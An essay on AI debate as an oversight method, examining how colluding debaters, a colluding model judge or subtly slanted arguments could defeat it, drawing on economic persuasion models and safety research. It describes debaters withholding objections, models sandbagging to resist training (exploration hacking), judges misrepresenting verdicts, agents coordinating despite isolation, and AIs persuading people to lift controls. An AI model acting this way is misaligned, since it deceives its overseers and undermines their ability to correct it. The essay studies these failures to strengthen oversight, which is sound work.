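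Suppose rivals settled on less information than colluders would provide. Any one of them could add enough evidence to produce the collusive outcome, but in equilibrium none wants to. Each is therefore at least as well off as under collusion, so their combined payoff is at least as high. But the colluders chose the outcome with the highest combined payoff, so this is impossible unless the two payoffs tie.

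The condition holds if every informant can run any test, including one that depends on a rival's results, such as a second test of only the samples that were positive in the rival's test. Gentzkow and Kamenica analyse that case separately in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017).

### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) gives the standard example. A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can order any investigation but must report the result truthfully.

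With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. After a complete investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. Each flagged defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

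Adding a defence lawyer who wants acquittals and can also run any test makes full disclosure the only equilibrium. If the judge thinks a defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, the lawyer can order a complete investigation and cut the chance of conviction from 100% to 50%. If the judge thinks guilt is 20% likely, the prosecutor can do the same and raise the chance of conviction from zero to 20%. One side or the other gains from more evidence until no doubt remains.

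| Who chooses the evidence | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Prosecutor and a real opponent | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor and a colluding "opponent" | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The judge facing the lone prosecutor fully understands the test and interprets every result correctly, but reaches the right verdict no more often than with no evidence.

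In the last row, the defence lawyer secretly wants convictions too. The prosecutor's test already produces the most convictions possible, so the lawyer adds nothing. The theorem still holds, because two people with the same aim reveal no less when they choose separately than when they choose together. They may even reveal more when they choose separately. If both happened to order complete investigations, neither could increase convictions by cancelling only his own, because the other investigation would still reveal everything. They could avoid this by agreeing on a plan.

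Lawyers with opposed aims can also collude if one can pay the other. Suppose a conviction is worth 2 to the prosecutor and an acquittal is worth 1 to the defence. Full disclosure gives them an average of 0.6 and 0.7 per case. The 60% test gives them 1.2 and 0.4, which is more in total. If the prosecutor pays the defence 0.45 per case to keep quiet, they get 0.75 and 0.85, so both do better than under full disclosure. If the two verdicts were worth the same amount, no payment could help both, which is why debate training uses zero-sum rewards.

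### When evidence can replace a reply

The prosecutor and the defence lawyer choose their tests without hearing each other, so they count as scripted by the standards of AI debate. The judge still gets every case right, whereas a scripted critic was almost useless in the counting game.

The defence lawyer has one move, the complete investigation, that defeats anything the prosecutor might do, so he does not need to know what the prosecutor did. In the counting game, by contrast, any such move would be too long for the judge to read. Verifiable evidence can therefore replace replies when the judge can take in all of it.

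It also matters that each side can investigate the whole case. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each informant can reveal information only about its own proposal. Informants reveal more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Two AI debaters would be in a similar position if each could quote only from its own half of the evidence.

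Unlike the lawyers here, real informants often know the truth before deciding what to reveal. Kamenica (2019) describes a version closer to practice, in which the informant publicly chooses how much to find out, sees the result in private and then decides which verifiable facts to disclose. A single informant reveals the same information as one who commits to publishing the result, as long as the judge knows how much the informant set out to learn.

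### When a sceptical judge needs no opponent

A judge can sometimes learn the whole truth from one biased informant. Suppose a consultant has five expert reports and can hide any of them but can't forge one. If the judge assumes every missing report is unfavourable, the consultant does best to produce all the favourable ones, and the judge learns how many of the five are favourable.

This works because the judge knows how many reports exist, that the consultant has all of them, and which answer the consultant is paid to defend. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between informants may be unnecessary when the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the informants' preferences. When the judge is not, competition isn't always enough, but it can make up for the judge's weakness if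 the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the judge is trying to serve the informants' interests.

Opposition between consultants can help a naive judge, who would side with a lone consultant who produces two favourable reports and hides three unfavourable ones. A second consultant defending the other answer would produce the three hidden reports, but one who wanted the same verdict would keep them hidden, leaving the judge with no more evidence than before.

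Even a real opponent can leave the judge worse off if evidence is expensive. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, experts must pay to investigate and can conceal what they find. Each has less reason to investigate when the other is likely to do so, and the judge may prefer one biased expert to two with opposite biases.

### A judge who can hear only two points

If a judge can examine only a few facts, replies become useful again. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best rules for such a judge. In one of their examples of the model, two people argue about which of two television channels is better.

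An expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which channel was better that day. Alice argues for channel A and Bob for channel B, and both have read all five reports. The judge wants to choose the channel that won on more days but has time for only two reports. Each debater can show only reports that favour their own side and can't lie about them. The five reports can come out in 32 ways, and the aim is to choose the wrong channel in as few of them as possible.

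If only Alice speaks, the judge could rule for her whenever she shows any two favourable reports, but she would win wrongly in the ten cases where she has exactly two. Under a better rule, she must show two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or favourable reports for both Thursday and Friday. If she has three favourable days, two of them must fall in the same group, so she never loses wrongly. She wins wrongly in only four cases, and no rule for a single speaker does better.

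When Alice and Bob speak at the same time and give one report each, the minimum number of errors rises to five. Under one of the best rules, Bob wins if his day is next to Alice's, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours. In ten of the cases, each side has to guess what the other will choose, and the judge is right only half the time.

A sequential debate can bring the errors down to three. Alice shows one report, and Bob wins only if he answers with a day the rule allows:

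| Alice shows | Bob has to answer with | Alice can win this way if she has |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday and Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday and Friday |

The judge gets 29 of the 32 cases right. Alice wrongly wins if her only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday, and wrongly loses if they are Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

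Restricting Bob's answers reduces the judge's errors, even though all five reports are equally good evidence. If any report counted as an answer, Bob would win whenever he had one good day, and the judge would be wrong in 15 cases. The judge would also be wrong in 15 cases if no report counted, because Alice would then win whenever she had one good day. Under the best rule, if Bob answers Monday with Thursday, the judge can infer that he doesn't have Tuesday, and so learns about three days from two reports.

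Nobody in the model can lie, so this benefit of replying does not come from exposing lies. The judge can infer from a reply that the speaker had no better one. The judge could not infer this if the speaker had written without seeing Alice's speech.

Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. People may already treat the failure to give the obvious answer as a concession. But the best rule is hard to put into ordinary words. A simpler rule, which requires Bob to answer from the same part of the week as Alice (Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday), produces seven errors, compared with four when Alice speaks alone under a rule based on the same two groups.

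The model is much closer to AI debate if Alice may make claims without proving them. She names three days that she says favour her channel, and Bob wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. The judge sees at most one report and makes no errors. As in the counting game, Bob has to see Alice's list before he responds.

Glazer and Rubinstein assume throughout that the debaters are rivals. We can work out what happens under the same rules if Bob secretly wants Alice to win:

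| Format | Errors with rivals | Errors if Bob helps Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone shows two reports | 4 | 4 |
| Both show one report at the same time | 5 | 15 |
| Alice shows one, then Bob answers | 3 | 15 |
| Alice names three days, and Bob may refute one | 0 | 16 |

In the last format, a colluding Bob refutes nothing, so Alice always wins and the judge is right only when Alice's channel is better. The more a format relies on Bob's reply, the less the judge learns if Bob isn't trying. A judge who thinks collusion is likely would do better to make Alice prove her case alone.

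### Experts who agree on a story

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studied whether a judge can design rules that make experts reveal all their information even when they collude over what to disclose. Under fairly general conditions, the judge can do so if and only if the resulting decision is *Pareto undominated* for the experts, meaning that no other outcome would make at least one expert better off without making another worse off.

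If two debaters want opposite verdicts, the right verdict passes this test, because any change that pleases one upsets the other. If they want the same thing, only their favourite outcome passes, so the judge can learn everything only if acting on the truth gives them what they already wanted. Asking better questions would not remove this limit, so the judge would have to change what the debaters want or add an informant with different interests.

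A newer approach uses each AI system's beliefs about the others. A preliminary paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treats AI systems as agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more. One of the paper's mechanisms rewards agents partly for how well their reports predict the reports of others. If agents of different types have different beliefs about each other, and rewards can be as large as necessary, the designer can use it to bring about any outcome.

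In a toy version with our own numbers, a well-behaved Alice thinks Bob is 80% likely to be well behaved, and a badly behaved Alice puts the chance at 30%. Alice reports her type, and the mechanism converts her report into the matching forecast of 80% or 30%. When Bob reports his own type, the mechanism fines Alice the square of the forecast's error. A badly behaved Alice expects a fine of 0.21 if she tells the truth and 0.46 if she lies. If she would gain more than the difference of 0.25 by lying, the designer can multiply all the fines by a thousand.

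The fines work only if Alice and Bob choose their reports independently. If they agree to both claim to be well behaved, Alice's forecast of 80% is nearly right every time and her fine falls to 0.04, which is less than she would pay for telling the truth. Multiplying the fines then makes collusion more attractive. The result still holds for agents who each decide for themselves, but peer scoring can't be the only defence against debaters with a joint plan.

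Bergemann and colleagues also examine *coupled rewards*, where what one agent gains by changing its action depends on what the other does. The human wants both agents' actions to match the facts, but each agent is biased by an unknown amount. If the human knows how the two biases are related, they can set rewards that reveal the biases and make the agents compete to do almost exactly what the human wants. Debate uses a simple form of coupled rewards, since each debater's score depends on the other's performance. But copies of one model could have biases the designer has not anticipated, and then the designer would not know which relationship to build into the rewards.

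### Debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge

All these models assume that the informants know how the judge will react. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and treat debate as a learning problem. They conclude that rivalry can be worse than cooperation.

In each round of the model, a proposer answers a new yes-or-no question and exchanges arguments with a responder, and then a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer is false, whatever the judge decides.

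One of their examples shows the value of a critic who objects. The same question comes up every round, and the proposer has two possible arguments, one sound and one unsound. After the sound argument, the judge always gives the true answer. After the unsound one, the judge agrees with whatever the responder says. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random, keeps them while they win, and replaces them when they lose.

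If the responder always backs the proposer, a false answer with an unsound argument wins every time. The proposer starts with that combination one time in four and never abandons it, so it makes at least 250 mistakes on average over 1,000 rounds. If the responder always objects, only the true answer with the sound argument survives, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

The responder who always agrees is not necessarily colluding. If we judge responders by the most rounds they could lose, they all score equally badly, because a proposer who is always right and argues soundly beats any of them. Training on that measure would give a responder no reason to object. Lechner and colleagues instead recommend measuring *regret*, which counts only the losses the responder could have avoided.

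Their case for cooperation uses a different example with two kinds of question. The judge answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. The other questions are new, and the true answer to each is no. But the judge says yes if the proposer picks the wrong one of two arguments and the responder attacks it. The proposer can't tell which argument is wrong, so whatever it does, it loses half of these rounds to a determined responder.

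Suppose the special question comes up 1,000 times in a row. A proposer that tosses a coin every time makes about 500 mistakes. This is still optimal play by the worst-case measure, because the proposer would have lost half the rounds anyway if the questions had been new. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they remember the first verdict.

But an opposed proposer could also remember the first verdict. It would then make at most one mistake here, and its worst case would be no worse than before. The theorem therefore shows that opposed debaters who meet this standard *can* fail badly, not that they must. The failure is largely due to the standard, which counts a proposer as optimal even if it ignores the first verdict.

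Cooperation in this model also differs greatly from collusion. Both debaters want the proposer's answers to be true, and the responder objects in good faith to lead the judge to the right conclusion. But cooperation and collusion can produce the same friendly transcript, and a developer can't easily train for cooperation. Nobody in this model sees the true answers, so the developer can't reward debaters for making few mistakes. Rewarding them based on the judge's verdicts would favour agreeing on whatever convinces the judge, whether or not it is true.

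Even well-meaning debaters learn badly from an unreliable judge. In another example, cooperating debaters choose their arguments at random, and the judge's verdict is true three-quarters of the time. If the debaters follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the verdict is also false in a random third of rounds, whatever they argue, only 2/3 × 3/4, or half, of all verdicts are true. The verdicts then carry no information, so the debaters continue to be wrong half the time.

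### Do AI debaters meet the assumptions?

The economic models mostly assume that informants can hide evidence but can't forge it. Full disclosure in the court example would break down if the prosecutor could make up his results. Debates about hidden stories come close to meeting this assumption when software checks the quotations, as do debates about programs when the judge can run a test. Debates in ordinary prose don't, unless the judge can look up what the debaters claim.

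The assumption that either side can investigate everything is less realistic. An honest debater who can't find the faulty step in an obfuscated argument can't settle every doubt at will, as the model's defence lawyer can. A judge also can't read unlimited evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein's model, in which the judge has time for two reports, is a better guide here, and in that model the judge benefits when one debater replies to the other.

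Developers can probably reproduce the sceptical judge of Milgrom and Roberts only in part, by controlling what each debater can read. A judge who knows that a consultant has read the whole story can be suspicious when the consultant quotes nothing. But the judge doesn't know what the story contains, and so can't tell whether the consultant is hiding a passage or has none to quote. People questioning dishonest consultants in the 2024 experiments had the same difficulty.

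Judges in these models also weigh evidence perfectly, unlike real judges, whether human or AI. Lechner and colleagues' last example suggests that judges' mistakes in weighing evidence could do more damage in training than in a single debate, because the debaters learn from every verdict.

The hardest assumption to check is that we know what the informants want. Economists can usually infer a lawyer's interests from the fee. When the informants are two copies of a language model, the developer knows the reward used in training but not whether the copies have acquired some other aim. By Zapechelnyuk's result, a shared aim could be enough to stop the judge from learning everything the copies know.

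## Debaters with a common interest: rewards, training and withheld objections

Either the scoring rules or training can give two debaters a shared aim. The scoring rules are easier to analyse. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovarik argues that several well-meant changes to the rules would give debaters a reason not to attack each other.

### A penalty for confusing the judge

Suppose Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. By Kovarik's figures, pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by five percentage points but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. To complete the calculation, we can assume that Bob starts with an even chance, that the five points apply whenever the judge isn't confused, and that a draw is worth half a win.

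If a confused judge declares a draw, speaking gives Bob an expected score of

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545.

Silence gives him 0.5, so he speaks. Now suppose the developer wants clearer debates and makes both sides lose when the judge is confused. Speaking then gives Bob

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495.

He does better by keeping quiet, and the judge never hears about the flaw.

More generally, let *p* be Bob's chance of winning if he says nothing, *g* the amount the objection adds, and *c* the chance of confusion. Under the penalty, he speaks only if (1 − *c*)(*p* + *g*) > *p*, which means

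*g* > *cp* / (1 − *c*).

With a 10% risk of confusion, the objection has to add 2.2 percentage points to Bob's chance of winning if that chance is 20%, 5.6 points if it is 50%, and 8.9 points if it is 80%. The penalty therefore most discourages objections from the debater who is ahead, who is usually the honest one in a debate that is working well.

Kovarik warns against both this penalty and rewarding both debaters when both make good proposals, although either change would probably improve an ordinary discussion between people. Either change creates a total reward that the debaters can protect together, so a debater benefits from raising an objection that threatens the total only if they gain enough from it to make up for the loss. Kovarik suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary of any rule that would give such people a conflict of interest.

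### Debaters who meet again

The penalty does more damage when the same debaters meet repeatedly. Suppose the objection is slightly stronger and adds eight points. In a single debate Bob now speaks despite the penalty, because he expects 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.522. Alice's expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378. In the next debate, Alice has an objection of the same kind and Bob is on the receiving end. Over the two debates, each of them averages the following:

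| If the judge is confused | Both always speak | Both always stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Under the penalty, each debater gains by speaking up today, but both do better if neither ever does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. People who play such games repeatedly can often keep cooperating, because anyone who stops can expect retaliation later.

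When confusion leads to a draw, Alice and Bob gain nothing by both staying silent. Each debate has one point to divide, so over any number of debates, Alice can get more only if Bob gets less. Either of them can also secure a fair share without the other's help by playing every debate as well as possible. Irving and colleagues made this argument about debaters that remember earlier debates. In a repeated zero-sum game, a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate as separate, so memory alone gives rivals no reason to collude.

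The argument covers only the score. Suppose Alice cares mostly about questions on medicine and Bob about questions on law. If Alice let Bob win on law and Bob let Alice win on medicine, both would get more of what they want, even though each debate still divided one point between them. So under strictly zero-sum rewards, debaters have a reason to collude only if they care about something the score doesn't measure.

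### Interests that the score leaves out

A reward rule doesn't determine what a trained model will aim for, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. A commenter on Kovarik's post pointed out that two debaters might learn different stand-ins for winning, which always coincided during training. In some unusual situation the stand-ins could no longer coincide, and both debaters might then count the result as a win.

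Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Kovarik gives the example of two enemies and a piece of chocolate. One thinks it is ordinary chocolate and the other thinks it is poisoned, so both are happy for the first to eat it.

Kovarik had assumed that the debaters would be copies of one model, which start with the same beliefs and the same stand-in for winning. Using copies removes most such cases, but the debaters may still have a common interest, depending on what they want. If each copy wants its own side to win, their aims conflict. But if the model wants the judge to approve a particular plan, copying it guarantees that both debaters share that aim, whichever sides they defend.

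Kovarik treats getting an AI system to care only about winning by argument as a separate problem, which arises for any advanced system. He thinks a developer who relies on the second debater to solve it has already made a mistake.

### What silence costs in training

A debater that shares an aim with its opponent still loses reward when it withholds an objection. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses this lost reward as its main defence against collusion. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works in an offline datacentre and sends back papers. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking data, so the developer uses debate training to make it honest.

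If Bob sees a flaw and says nothing, he loses a debate he could have won. If he sometimes mentions such flaws, he wins some of those debates, and training makes him more likely to mention them. Over the course of 10,000 debates, training has about 100 attempts to learn from if he speaks up once in 100 debates, but probably none if he speaks up once in a billion.

Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of trial and error, which researchers call exploration. *Exploration hacking* is when a model strategically changes what it tries during training to influence the result. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for it in *Exploration Hacking*. On some of the training tasks, the model must almost never produce the behaviour the developer hopes to reinforce. It must also be able to produce that behaviour, so a model that lacks the skill doesn't count.

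To test whether reinforcement learning can overcome such resistance, Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform deliberately on selected biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the hidden ability. The models resisted while still doing well on related tasks. But automated monitors detected the resistance, as did adding random noise to the models' weights, and training on harmless worked examples quickly restored the ability.

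The researchers had built this resistance in, and the tasks were not debates, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would resist training of their own accord. Jang and colleagues also looked for the tendency in existing frontier models. When they had enough information about their training, some models reasoned explicitly about holding back. They could devise such plans and mainly lacked a tendency to act on them.

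Debate between copies makes the problem harder to notice. On an ordinary task, a model that avoids every rewarded action may produce a flat reward curve, from which the developer can at least tell that something is wrong. When two copies divide one point per debate, their average score is always 0.5, whether they argue well or withhold every serious objection, so the developer has to look for other evidence.

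### Searching for unclaimed reward

The safety case sketch calls the missing evidence an *exploration guarantee*. It would show that a model isn't giving up substantial reward by leaving good strategies untried. This is attractive partly because the developer would only need to show that no much better strategy was available, without defining scheming or working out the model's motives.

UK AISI also published the sketch on an online forum, where a reader objected that the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. A team member replied that the team shared this worry and aimed to address it with exploration guarantees. Bob could earn more by mentioning a flaw than by deliberately leaving it out, so evidence that he had little to gain from trying anything else would be some evidence that he wasn't colluding in this way. The team member added that nobody yet knew whether any of the proposed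 methods would work.

Such a guarantee would roughly limit how often Bob can withhold objections. Suppose a developer shows that Bob's average score is within ε of the best he could achieve against Alice, and that each objection he withholds would have raised his chance of winning by δ. He can then withhold objections in at most ε/δ of his debates. If ε is one percentage point and δ is 50 percentage points, the limit is 2% of debates. If δ is only 5 percentage points, the limit rises to 20%, although withholding objections that rarely change the verdict also harms the judge less.

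Bob could still choose which 2% to spoil, so the sketch applies only where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. It assumes that effective sabotage would take many errors, and it includes regular resets of the datacentre and continued debate training while the agent is in use. These measures would not protect a decision that a single false verdict could ruin.

The sketch lists several ways to look for unclaimed reward. One is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If he can't reduce her score much, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back. This test can miss collusion, because Alice's score also stays high if Bob is still sparing her. Starting the new opponent from a different model would make the result more convincing.

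Another method is to have a weaker model that the developer trusts write many objections to Alice's argument, then check whether the best of them would have done better than Bob's. If each objection has a 2% chance of identifying the flaw, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent objections will identify it. If the chance per objection is 0.1%, the overall chance is under 10%. A better objection from the trusted model shows that Bob fell short, but a failure to find one may only mean that the flaw was too hard for the trusted model to find as well.

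Other suggestions include training a model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring, and examining a debater's internal workings for signs of why its training levelled off. All of these were early ideas in 2025. The sketch states, "We do not currently know how to get robust exploration guarantees", and describes the assumption that exploration hacking is the main obstacle as "mostly a hunch".

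A critic in the forum discussion doubted that a general solution would be much easier than aligning AI. The critic imagined an AI system that knows a password its developer can check but can't guess. A random password of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so the system will never produce it by accident. A guarantee covering this case would let the developer extract any checkable knowledge from any system, and the critic thought achieving this would involve most of the difficulty of alignment.

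Most flaws in an argument are easier to find by chance than a password. The same critic thought that handling some cases, at some levels of ability, "seems very doable". But a flaw that only a superhuman debater can see may be more like the password, and harder to find by chance. The critic also expected debaters to keep improving a little with more training, which would make it hard to tell when they had explored enough.

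### A judge that joins in

If Bob stays silent, he gives up reward only if the judge would have rewarded his objection. If the judge would have ignored it, Bob loses nothing, and even a perfect search would find no better strategy. An exploration guarantee therefore helps little unless the developer can also trust the judge.

People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so the safety case sketch uses a model that simulates their verdicts. The sketch considers that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. It proposes to guard against this by showing that the model isn't capable of it. A simulated judge doesn't need superhuman abilities, so testing its skill at planning and deception might be enough.

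In the forum discussion, the team accepted that the sketch barely addresses collusion between debaters and judge. Another commenter expected the debaters, the judge or all three together to persuade people to release them from their controls. The team agreed that the weakest part of the sketch is its claim that errors would do little damage, because an AI system might interfere with the safeguards directly or persuade people to abandon them.

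A judge can also be too weak to check the debaters' arguments. In the programming and puzzle debates of 2026, a critic helped only the judges that checked its claims for themselves. The developer needs a judge that is able to check an argument but not capable enough to conspire, and there may be no such model for the hardest questions.

As a safeguard, Irving and colleagues proposed showing the same debates to the model judge and to people and comparing their verdicts. If the model disagrees with people in 1% of debates, 300 randomly chosen comparisons have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. If it disagrees in one debate in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.3%. Random comparisons can therefore catch a generally unreliable judge but would probably miss one that misjudged only a few important questions. People also disagree with each other, so a single mismatch would prove little.

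### Flaws that both copies overlook

Bob may also be silent because he never noticed the flaw. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they are likely to overlook some of the same things. This isn't collusion, since neither copy is following a plan or pursuing an aim, but the judge still hears no objection and reaches the same wrong verdict.

Suppose each debater overlooks a certain kind of flaw with probability *m*. If the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both overlook it is

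*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 20%, both miss the flaw 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5. If they always make the same mistakes, the flaw is missed 20% of the time, as often as it would be without Bob.

This may matter, because Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels of AI judges but not panels of copies of the same model. The evidence is indirect, since they tested judges, not debaters, and panel accuracy doesn't measure how much individual mistakes overlap.

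Copies of the same model are evenly matched, so developers still have a reason to use them. Two different models would probably share fewer blind spots, but one might be much stronger than the other.

Overlapping mistakes also weaken repeated checks. In the sketch, a checking model debates each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose each debate wrongly passes a false paper 10% of the time. If the debates were independent, the paper would pass all three of them only 0.1% of the time. If the same blind spot or shared aim caused every failure, it would pass all three 10% of the time.

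A developer trying to tell a withheld objection from a blind spot could borrow the second condition that Jang and colleagues set for exploration hacking. They suggest that a model has a hidden ability if it shows the ability when someone rewords the prompt or slightly changes its weights. The developer could therefore ask Bob's model to review Alice's argument outside the debate. If it finds the flaw, Bob wasn't blind to it, though he may have left it out because he misjudged what would persuade the judge. If it doesn't, it may be blind to the flaw or still holding back. Training it on examples of good objections could help separate these two cases, since a sudden improvement would suggest that it already had the ability.

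The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More exploration can bring out an objection only if some variation in Bob's behaviour would produce it. Otherwise, the developer needs a different model or a person to raise it.

### Measurements that assume opposition

Estimates of how well debate works usually assume that the debaters oppose each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured how well AI overseers do against more capable models in four games, and debate looked the most promising. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judge.

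Engels and colleagues then estimated the success of a chain of supervision, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one until the stronger one can be trusted too. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. For a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, they estimated these success rates:

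| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in computer code | 10.0% |
| A war game about an AI system trying to escape | 9.4% |

They list as a limitation their assumption that the debaters faithfully oppose each other, since advanced agents might instead work together to deceive the judge. The promising result depends heavily on this assumption. When two capable debaters argue for opposite answers, much of their extra skill cancels out. If they worked together, all of it would push the judge in the same direction. The 51.7% is therefore an estimate for debaters who faithfully oppose each other and doesn't measure how a judge would do against a colluding pair.

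Researchers could test this with models like those that Jang and colleagues built. They would train two debaters to leave out one kind of objection, put them through ordinary debate training, and see whether the objection came back. They would also measure how much the judge's accuracy fell in the meantime, and test whether investigators could pick out the colluding pairs without being told which they were. This would show whether training can undo collusion and whether investigators can detect it, but not how often debaters would collude without being trained to.

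Large-scale coordination between AI agents is at least plausible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a hacking evaluation even though they were supposed to be isolated, and that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. However, this was not a debate, and the agents had a common objective from the start.

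### Correct verdicts with a slant

Debaters can also influence a judge without causing a wrong verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can prove this with many sets of true facts. If she also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, she can choose facts that suggest neglect. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms an opinion about its owners that nobody has debated.

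Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, use this example to explain a gap in the usual guarantees. They distinguish a debater's task objective, such as winning, from a latent objective, which is any other effect it might pursue through the debate. The gap exists whenever several strategies win about equally often but have different side effects, because a debater can then pick whichever serves its latent objective and still perform acceptably on the task.

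Holland and colleagues prove this for the doubly-efficient debate protocol, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step of a long computation and Bob may challenge any estimate. Human judgements are noisy, so the rules must tolerate small errors. In the simplest case, the judge rejects a challenged estimate if it appears wrong by at least 1/600. A consistent slant of less than 1/2,400 hardly affects Alice's chance of winning against an honest critic.

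Such a slant reveals almost nothing at any single step, but its effect accumulates. The paper measures how much the transcript reduces the judge's uncertainty about the undebated matter. For a slant of size Δ over *T* steps, this reduction grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until there is little left to learn. With Δ = 1/2,400, Δ²*T* reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. This is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out a constant, but it suggests the effect would build up slowly in this protocol. In ordinary prose, a debater has far more freedom to choose and order facts, so a slant could matter much sooner.

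Some of this extra information is harmless. In another of the paper's examples, an algorithm searches a list for any marked item. Three-quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list, but the reader doesn't know which half. An honest random search returns a correct item, and the item's position makes the reader 75% confident about which half has more marked items. The main theorem likewise concerns how much a judge could learn about something outside the debate, and doesn't show that the judge would believe anything false.

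As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues would let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent errors as well as a single estimate. Accidental errors partly cancel in the average because they fall on both sides of the truth, but a consistent slant remains. The judge can therefore use a threshold √*N* times stricter for an average over *N* steps. With 10,000 steps, the threshold falls from 1/600 to 1/60,000.

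In the simplest case, the paper proves that a consistent slant of at least 1/(150√*N*) leaves Alice with at most a 1 in 150 chance of winning. If she defends a true claim without a slant, she wins at least 60% of the time. By this formula, the proof covers slants that were previously safe only if the window is longer than 256 steps. A longer window catches smaller slants but gives the judge more to check. The paper claims only to limit the kind of slant it studies, and it does not test the method in an experiment.

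The proofs also assume an honest critic, so the check does nothing by itself if Bob shares Alice's latent objective. But under the new rules, Bob gives up a debate he could have won if he ignores a detectable slant, and an exploration guarantee could in principle expose him. Under the old rules, he couldn't win by objecting to a small slant in a correct argument, so a search for unclaimed reward would find nothing wrong.
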